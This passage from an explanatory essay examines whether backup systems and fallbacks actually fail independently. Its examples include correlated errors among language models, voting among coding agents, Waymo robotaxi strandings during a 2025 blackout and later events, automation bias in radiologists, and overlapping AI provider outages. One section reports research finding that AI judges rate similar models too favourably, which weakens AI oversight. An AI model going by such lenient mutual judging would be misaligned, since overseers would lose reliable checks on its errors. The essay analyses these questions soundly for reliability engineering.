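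The value of r must also be measured on inputs where the main component fails. A fallback that works on 95% of ordinary inputs may do much worse on those, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. If it works on only 60% of them, the arrangement in the example masks 54% of failures instead of 85.5%. The same applies when the fallback is a person, who may also have many other cases to handle at that moment.

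Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 study that measured the combined effect of detection and fallback. Professional programmers built a system to commercial standards in which a second version took over when the first failed a check. The system masked about 70% of the first version's failures. This would happen, for example, if the check caught 80% of the failures and the second version worked in 87.5% of those cases.

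Many AI systems give answers that are harder to check than a sorted list. A hospital can't immediately check whether a sepsis score is right, so it may have to rely on a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet missed more than 60% of anomalies on average. If a checker missed 60% of a model's failures, even a perfect fallback would prevent only 40% of them.

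## Do different AI models fail on the same cases?

Language models have made it easy to get a second version of a program or a second opinion on a question, but different models may fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, so they may well have the same gaps.

### Measuring shared errors

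Two good models agree often because both are usually right, so their rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether they fail on the same cases. The table shows two invented pairs of models. "Agreement" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the share if their errors were independent.

| Pair | Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Expected |
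|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% | 82% |
| C and D | 60% | 48% | 28% | 76% | 52% |

A and B agree more often than C and D do, but they are both wrong no more often than they would be if their errors were independent. C and D are each wrong on 40% of questions, so if their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 16% (0.4 × 0.4). They are actually both wrong on 28%.

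Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for accuracy:

error consistency = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This measure is 0 for A and B, and (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5 for C and D. It is 1 when two models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

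Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. This matters in a vote, where two wrong answers can outvote a right one only if they match. Goel and colleagues therefore devised CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which uses the same formula but counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models count as close even if they narrowly prefer different options. The agreement expected by chance changes too, because two models that choose at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question match a third of the time.

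Suppose C and D answer four-option questions with complete confidence, and choose the same wrong option in half of the cases where both are wrong. Their answers match on 62% of questions, because both are right on 48% and both choose the same wrong option on 14%. By chance, both would be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, with a one-in-three chance of choosing the same wrong option, so the expected match is 36% + 16%/3, or about 41%. This gives a CAPA of about 0.35. If C and D always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, CAPA would be 0.59.

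When Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to popular language models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model right on 67%. But in a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

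### Exam questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards.

| Source of the questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
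| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, matched more often than they would by chance. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate what makes two models share errors. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. According to the regression, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average have a rate of matching wrong answers about 13.5 points higher than two average models.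 An operator who picks the two best models on a leaderboard may therefore get a pair that shares more errors than most, even if the models come from different companies.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so random choice is a low standard of comparison. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to agree on a wrong answer, and this affects accurate models most because they make fewer real errors. The same problem affects a third test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions. The models' errors were strongly correlated, but the researchers measured them all against the same human ratings, so one odd rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

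### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

Voting among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 12 providers on a benchmark that includes 305 four-option questions. When several models got one of these questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%.

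Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but whether it helps depends on the alternative. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and the vote did better than 11 of them. Voting would therefore be better than picking a model blindly, but worse than first testing the models on a few hundred questions and using the best one. The vote also gave the two weakest models, which were right on less than 60% of questions, the same weight as the best, so a vote among the top four might have done better.

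At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because fifteen programs guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Models from the same company did not always give similar answers. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more often with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the four most accurate models, each from a different company, agreed closely with one another. This fits Kim and colleagues' results for HELM, but the measure here was how often two models gave the same answer, which is high for accurate models even if their errors are unrelated.

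### Knight and Leveson's task, given to coding agents

Programs allow a cleaner test of shared failures than exam questions because researchers can run them on a huge number of inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the missile-interceptor specification that Knight and Leveson's students had used. They combined 23 models with Pascal, Python and Rust to get 69 combinations of model, programming language and harness (the software that lets a model edit files and run code). Each combination wrote one program. As in the original experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

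Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A faulty program would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

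Changing the tool or the language did little to prevent this mistake. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 65% for pairs that used the same harness and 55% for pairs that used different ones.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their result strong evidence for running several versions. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the majority answer was wrong on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. In 68% of the groups, the majority answer was never wrong.

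The average of 387 failures per program is high mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half the total for all 48. Without it, the average would have been about 173, so discarding that program alone would have achieved most of the improvement. Voting protects well against such an outlier, because two sound programs outvote it. It gives no protection when two of the three programs have the geometry mistake, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, about as often as a typical faulty program.

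Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex. A team with one of these 27 would gain nothing from voting, but the 200 acceptance tests could not identify them. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and it would take about 7,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. More testing is therefore an alternative to voting when the team can determine the right answers, as the researchers could with their reference program. Voting is more useful without such a reference.

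### Why studies of generated code reach different verdicts

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and dropped programs that failed any of three basic tests. They counted a program, or a group of programs that vote, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test for that problem.

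They compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if a single program is reliable on 88% of problems, a vote of independent programs would be reliable on 95%, and the real vote is reliable on 91%, then voting has achieved three of the seven possible percentage points, or 43%. In the experiment, single programs were reliable on 88% of problems on average, votes of three on 90% and votes of five on 91%. Votes of three achieved 43% of the possible gain and votes of five achieved 44%, so adding two programs hardly changed the proportion.

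No combination of models did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, was reliable on 98% of problems alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS voting with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. None of the 12 models was among the largest of 2026, which would probably have higher absolute figures.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) report far larger gains in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They collected programs for three old contest tasks from 14 models and from people who had submitted solutions to a website before language models were common. Their basic measure of improvement is the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. For one task, this ratio was about 44,000 for pairs of a C++ program and a Java program, both written by language models.

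The three experiments asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Experiment | System | The system fails when | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | Three programs that vote | Two or more fail | Average program | About 3 times fewer failures |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Three or five programs that vote | The majority fails on any test | Gain if failures were independent | 43% to 44% of that gain |
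| Nogueira and colleagues | The same | The same | Best single model | No improvement |
| Almeida and colleagues | Two programs | Both fail | Average program | Often hundreds or thousands of times fewer failures |

Counting a pair of programs as failed only when both fail is a lenient standard. It suits an emergency stop that either program can trigger. For most other outputs, the system would also need a way to determine which answer is right when the two differ.

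The largest ratios also depend on how many programs in the pool are perfect. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 programs in a pool never fail and one fails on 10% of inputs. The average failure rate of a single program is 1 in 10,000. If you pick twice at random from the full pool, the chance of getting the faulty program both times is one in a million, so the average failure rate of a pair is 1 in 10 million. The improvement ratio is 1,000, even though the pool has only one faulty program and so no variety in failures. There is no improvement over the best single program, because that program never fails.

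To study high levels of reliability, Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable programs step by step, which leaves pools of this sort. They warn that ratios at these extremes should be read with caution. One ratio, for pairs of a human program and one from a smaller model, is above 2.9 million, but they call it deceptive because the pair's reliability came almost entirely from the human program. Their results are good evidence that adding a second program usually helps someone who would otherwise pick one at random. They are consistent with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that the best model alone is hard to beat.

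### A million steps without an error

The best result for voting comes from a task with a known procedure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would typically make its first mistake after about 100 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

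Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move and includes only the information needed for that move. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If the model gives the right move with probability p, and there is only one rival answer, then:

chance that the right move wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99%. With a required lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 steps. That is about one error over the whole puzzle, so the chance of a perfect run is 34%. With a lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%. This takes only about four calls per move, because the first four votes nearly always go to the right answer. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively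 small models were sufficient.

All the votes in this design can come from the same model, although that was the least effective way to vote in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment. A model is unlikely to misunderstand a small, clear step consistently, so most errors are random and a second attempt is unlikely to repeat them. These errors resemble the transient hardware faults that identical computers can outvote. By contrast, writing a whole program involves choosing a method, and a model that chooses a bad method will often choose it again.

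The formula also shows that when a model consistently misunderstands a step, more votes make the error more likely to win. If the model gives the right move only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces that move's chance of winning to about 16%, and a lead of eight reduces it to about 4%. Meyerson and colleagues state that, at every step, the right answer must be likely and no wrong answer may be more likely. To reduce repeated errors, MAKER also discards any response with warning signs such as a faulty format, since a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

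Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the researchers knew in advance how to divide the task into steps. Each step also has an exact answer, so the program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the whole puzzle; they used the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out long tasks reliably. Much office work shares some of the puzzle's features, such as copying entries from forms into a database. But voting protects only against errors made within a step. If an earlier tool has recorded the wrong position of a disk, every vote starts from the same false information, which is a common-cause failure.

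### Which differences between models help

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether mixing models, programming languages or prompt styles makes voting among three programs more reliable. Voting achieved 27% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently when all three came from the same model, and 44% when models were mixed. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, while mixing prompt styles raised it only from 41% to 44%. Using another model therefore helps more than asking the same model to be more creative.

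The benefit of adding a second model also depends on both its accuracy and the cases in which it fails. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash shared the fewest failures, and votes of five programs from those two achieved 69% of the possible gain. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less accurate than GPT-OSS, so the system started from a lower level. One pair of weak models got worse as more programs were added.

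Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models on contest programs, unlike on exam questions. The two comparisons used different measures of shared failure and involved different kinds of errors. In the contest programs, many of the weaker models' solutions shared simple faults that the strongest models avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether writing programs in different languages reduces shared failures. Almeida and colleagues found that mixing languages helped a lot, especially when the languages were as different as C++ and Java. In Ron and colleagues' data, 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Both results make sense if the effect depends on the fault, because a language that handles large whole numbers differently can avoid an overflow but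 can't correct a mistake in geometry.

Using models from different vendors only partly protects against shared failures. Ghanem lists what two models may have in common: training data, an ancestor model, the vendor's training procedure, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing vendors removes the shared training procedure and sometimes the shared ancestor, but the models usually still have a lot of training data in common. Ghanem expects tools of another kind, such as a program that analyzes code by fixed rules or a mathematical proof, to be more independent, but only for the types of fault they cover.

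Pairing human-written programs with machine-written ones can also reduce shared failures. In one of Almeida and colleagues' tasks, where single programs were equally reliable on average, pairs of one human and one machine program had an improvement ratio of about 6,300, compared with 3,300 for two machine programs and 170 for two human ones. These ratios are inflated as described above, so the comparison between them is more informative than their absolute values. In some of the pools, human and machine programs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is the favorable case that Littlewood and Miller's theory allows.

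### Unusual inputs and missing knowledge

All these experiments used tasks, inputs and answer keys prepared in advance, so they provide little direct evidence about conditions that nobody anticipated. They do provide some evidence about how shared failures change as inputs become more unusual.

Nogueira and colleagues tested ordinary inputs and edge cases separately. An edge case lies at the limit of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input. Their score for shared failures is 0 when two programs fail together only as often as expected by chance. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, but it also grows with the number of tests, and problems averaged 20.6 edge cases and only 10 ordinary tests. After a rough correction for this difference, the correlation between two programs' failures is about 0.68 on ordinary inputs and 0.77 on edge cases. A second program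 is therefore less useful as a backup on edge cases, where the first is under most strain. Edge cases belong to the mildest grade of unforeseen condition, and failures could well be more strongly correlated in the harder grades.

In one of Almeida and colleagues' tasks, a program receives two whole numbers and must answer a question about the numbers between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, about 43% of the human programs failed. The larger number comes first in exactly that many cases, so many programmers had probably made the unstated assumption that the smaller one always would. Programs from the commercial models failed on only about 2.5% of those cases, so a second source of programs handled cases that many human programs did not. But as Almeida and colleagues point out, solutions to such contest tasks, and discussions of them, have been online for years. The models may have learned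 about this trap from them, which would not be possible in a new situation.

Models can fail on the same questions because they all lack the necessary information, as some of the Colombian law questions show. One of the ten hardest concerned a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which Manrique and colleagues believe was too recent for the models' training data. Only one of the 15 models got it right. Two others concerned an official resolution whose text was not in the prompt; one model answered one of these correctly, and none answered the other correctly. A sixteenth model with the same gap would add another wrong vote, but a model that could look up the ruling and the resolution might answer correctly.

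## What happens when the fallback is needed everywhere at once?

When several models lack the same information, an operator's last resort is often a person. A small staff can back up a large system if the system's failures are spread out over time, but a condition that affects the whole system at once can bring more requests for help than the staff can answer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had this problem in San Francisco in December 2025.

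### The blackout of December 20, 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits at the intersection for the answer.

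According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning cars to the depot because some of its facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

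The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area had 1,593 such stops, about two per car. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the stops would amount to at most about 23% of the crossings.

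In March 2026, the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which matches the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

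The city's fallback was a Waymo hotline for first responders. City emergency staff called it 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The same overload therefore delayed help for both the cars and the people trying to get around them. Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up texting the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

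The harm to traffic is hard to measure from these figures because a two-minute stop at the curb and an hour in the middle of an intersection each count as one stoppage. Waymo first claimed that its stoppage data were confidential, then voluntarily released the total. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Why a queue can grow so quickly

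A staff that normally has time to spare can fall far behind, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 helpers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 100 a minute. On a normal evening, the cars send an average of 40 requests a minute. If the cars ask for unrelated reasons, that number typically varies by only about 6 from minute to minute, and the helpers almost never fall behind.

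During a blackout, many cars ask at once and for the same reason. If requests arrive at a rate of a per minute and the helpers can clear c per minute, then after t minutes:

requests waiting = (a − c) × t

wait for a new request = (a − c) × t / c

At 150 requests a minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 4 minutes, a new request waits 2 minutes, long enough for the car's stop to count as a stoppage in California. After 20 minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting and a new one waits 10 minutes. If requests then fall to 80 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 50 minutes to clear.

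The operator in this example could keep up by having 75 helpers on duty instead of 50. It could also halve the number of requests, which would leave 75 a minute and no queue. Extra helpers are useful in any kind of surge but sit idle on most days. Reducing requests costs less, but engineers have to know which requests the cars can safely stop sending.

Real queues can grow faster than the formula suggests, because a waiting car can block the road and become an unusual obstacle for the cars behind it, which may then request help too. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some of the robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. It suggested that staff might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

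Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all of them had been on duty and ignored every other city, each would have had to handle about 12 of the 829 cars. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure", meaning that the company had not managed a surge of cars needing help at the same time. More assistants would not have been enough everywhere, because the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot reach an assistant even when one is free.

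### Waymo's repairs and the next two strandings

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. A sudden rise in these requests now sets off an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. At the hearing, the company described more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

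These are sensible preparations for another blackout. Like the simple count of sepsis alarms that could have warned hospitals early in the pandemic, the alert works without a diagnosis of the cause. But it counts only requests about dark signals. An alert based on the total number of waiting requests would also respond to a surge that nobody had foreseen.

San Francisco's next large disruption was on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. Waymo's cars stalled in travel lanes despite advance planning and a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage the traffic. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, some reportedly ran out of battery power, and the tow trucks sent for them got stuck in the same traffic. Some removals took three to four hours. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's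 High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number of cars at around a dozen.

The tow trucks were the backup for cars that remote staff could not move, but they needed the same streets. This was a common-cause failure, like the overloaded hotline in December. The blackout software could not have helped because the signals were working. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo replied to the mayor's later criticism by saying its cars had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games. The cars can therefore handle some crowds, but evidently not all.

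On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of its cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five still got stuck, by the mayor's count. Staff needed half an hour to move one of them remotely into the right-hand lane. The company suspended the service at about 11 a.m.

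Flooding was a known problem by then. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars and issued a software update after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another car then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In the San Francisco videos, cars had stopped in or near the water and were blocking traffic. More cautious software may have replaced one failure with a milder one, but Waymo has not confirmed this.

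Freeway construction zones also caused trouble more than once. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. It later resumed the rides, but on November 5 three cars drove into a construction zone on U.S. Route 101. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the new incidents occurred despite corrective actions taken after the May incidents.

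The number of stranded cars fell from at least 63 in December to about a dozen in July and five or more in November, but this is weak evidence of improvement. The counts measure different things, and the December blackout affected nearly a third of the city, while the July trouble was concentrated around the waterfront. Neither later event tested the cars against a citywide failure of traffic lights, so neither shows whether the repair for dark signals works.

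Waymo got quicker at withdrawing its cars. In December, it suspended service almost an hour after requests had surged. On November 18, it reduced the fleet beforehand. The following Monday, it stopped service at 4 a.m. because forecasters expected another storm to bring rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Withdrawing the fleet is a useful fallback because the software doesn't have to handle the particular condition.

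It requires a warning, however, and an earthquake comes without one. Axios points out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could then block emergency crews. A large fleet can also stop suddenly in good weather. In April 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Suspending a service also leaves passengers without transport on a day when some may need it most.

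### The crash record

Waymo's strongest defense is that its cars crash less than human drivers. At the March hearing, the company said its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries across all its driverless miles. The company's figures compare its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

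If the company's figures are even roughly right, the cars have prevented many injuries, and a few evenings of blocked streets do not cancel that. The policy of waiting when unsure caused some of the trouble, but it may also have contributed to the good record, because it probably prevents some collisions.

Crash rates measure a different risk from the one the blackout exposed. They leave out an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. They are also averages, so they don't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. A city can easily handle 1,593 stops spread over a year, about four a day, but it may not have the people or the open roads to handle them in one evening.

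A stalled robotaxi can also take more work to clear than a stalled human driver, who can respond to an officer's wave. Missy Cummings of George Mason University estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a *Fast Company* investigation. The article also quotes an Austin police officer who said that the cars don't always have problems, but when they do, the problems are much harder to deal with than a human driver's.

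### How well people do as a fallback

Waymo had too few helpers for the surge, but even an available person may respond slowly or make the same mistake as the machine. Designers who hand control to a human driver have to allow time for the driver to notice the request, look at the road and act. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured this time for 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles per hour. The drivers faced no emergency and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 meters in 1.9 seconds and 800 meters in 25.7 seconds.

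Drivers react faster when they see danger, so these times do not predict responses in an emergency, but they do show why a designer should not plan around the average. An 8-second handover might be long enough for most drivers but too short for the slowest. Waymo's design avoids this problem because the car stops and waits, so a slow answer delays traffic instead of leaving a moving car without a driver.

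The other difficulty is automation bias, as when a nurse examines a patient less closely because the sepsis score is reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct assessment.

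| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. But an operator who relies on people to catch a model's errors needs the figures in the right-hand column. Inexperienced radiologists got about four in five cases right when the suggestion was correct, but corrected only one in five of the wrong suggestions, so a hospital that judged them by the first figure would overestimate their ability to catch errors. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced group missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

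Remote assistants may be open to the same bias. If a car sends a request to cross a dark intersection and the answer is nearly always yes, an assistant with hundreds of cars waiting has good reason to answer quickly. A queue can therefore make the answers worse as well as slower. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the cases designers could not automate, while giving them less practice at the work. In a blackout, the assistants on duty might face a situation that few of them have seen before.

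### Switching between AI providers

A company that uses a language model can fall back on another provider when its first one fails. On September 3, 2026, outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped, so a customer set up to switch among them could have found all three disrupted. No common cause has been confirmed.

Overlapping outages can be a coincidence. If each of three services has some disruption on one day in ten, independently of the others, all three will have one on the same day about once in 1,000 days. If each has a disruption on one day in five, this will happen once in 125 days, or about three times a year. Disruptions at the same time of day would be rarer. How surprising September 3 was depends on how often each service normally has trouble and how serious an outage has to be to count.

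Separate companies can also share a supplier. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X at the same time. Cloudflare traced the fault to a configuration file that had grown too large for its software to load. Customers who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that day would still have depended on Cloudflare.

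Switching can also make providers fail together. If three providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity and one goes down, splitting its load evenly between the other two adds 35% to each. Each then needs 105% of its capacity, so both slow down or refuse requests. To absorb the loss of one provider, all three would have to stay below two-thirds of their capacity. Programs that automatically retry failed requests add more load, just as stalled robotaxis create new requests for help. Nobody has shown that this happened on September 3, but the possibility is a reason not to treat competing providers' outages as independent.

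Switching still protects customers well against an outage confined to one company. In a wider outage, its value depends on whether the two services use the same cloud or network company and whether the backup provider has promised enough capacity, both of which a customer can check beforehand. The customer also has to test its prompts and tools on the backup model, because a different model may format answers differently or follow instructions less closely. A switch that responds only to error messages won't be triggered by a decline in quality like Anthropic's in 2025.

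For essential work, a customer could keep a smaller model on its own computers, or a procedure that staff can follow without a model. These would do less than the main service, but they wouldn't have to compete for capacity with everyone else's fallback. The Simplex architecture is based on the same reasoning.

### The argument against adding safeguards

Some accident researchers think that redundancy can cause the failures it is supposed to prevent. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and in which events unfold too fast for anyone to intervene. Each safety device adds another part, and so more possible interactions. Perrow's examples include the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate installed as a safety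 feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

Waymo's confirmation requests fit this argument well. The company says it introduced them out of caution during its early deployment. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, and the additional check left some of them standing in intersections. The check may still have been worth having if remote assistants stopped cars from entering unsafe intersections often enough.

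In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes three ways redundancy can backfire. An added component can bring down the others. People may also do less because they assume somebody else will act, as when two reviewers each rely on the other to read the code carefully. And an organization that feels safer may take more risks, for example by expanding a fleet because remote staff can rescue it.

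A simple calculation shows the first of these effects. Suppose a machine can run on any one of its engines, each engine fails on 1% of trips, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the machine. With one engine, the machine fails on 1% of trips. The failure rate is lowest with two engines, at about 0.21%, almost all of it from explosions. With three, it rises to 0.30%, because the third engine adds another chance of an explosion and there were few other failures left to prevent.

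Redundancy can also hide faults. While a backup works, users see no failure, and the operator may not realize how much the system depends on the backup. Waymo says its confirmation requests had been effective in smaller outages. Those successes gave little sign of what would happen when hundreds of cars needed the same staff. At Anthropic, a software workaround similarly concealed a deeper fault until engineers removed the workaround.

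In *When Failure Is an Option* (2009), John Downer objects to using redundancy as proof of reliability. Engineers often cannot test a critical system long enough to demonstrate its reliability, so they calculate it from the failure rates of its redundant parts. Downer argues that this moves the uncertainty into the assumption that the parts fail independently and into the reliability of the mechanism that switches between them. Software engineers such as Knight and Leveson reached much the same view from their own experiments and warned about predictions that assume independence.

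Engineers can accept most of these criticisms and still defend redundancy. In the engine example, the second engine cut failures almost fivefold, and a shield that kept an explosion from damaging the other engines would make a third worthwhile again. Airliners routinely land safely after losing an engine. The critics' examples show that a safeguard can do net harm, but not how often, because people rarely investigate failures that a backup prevented.

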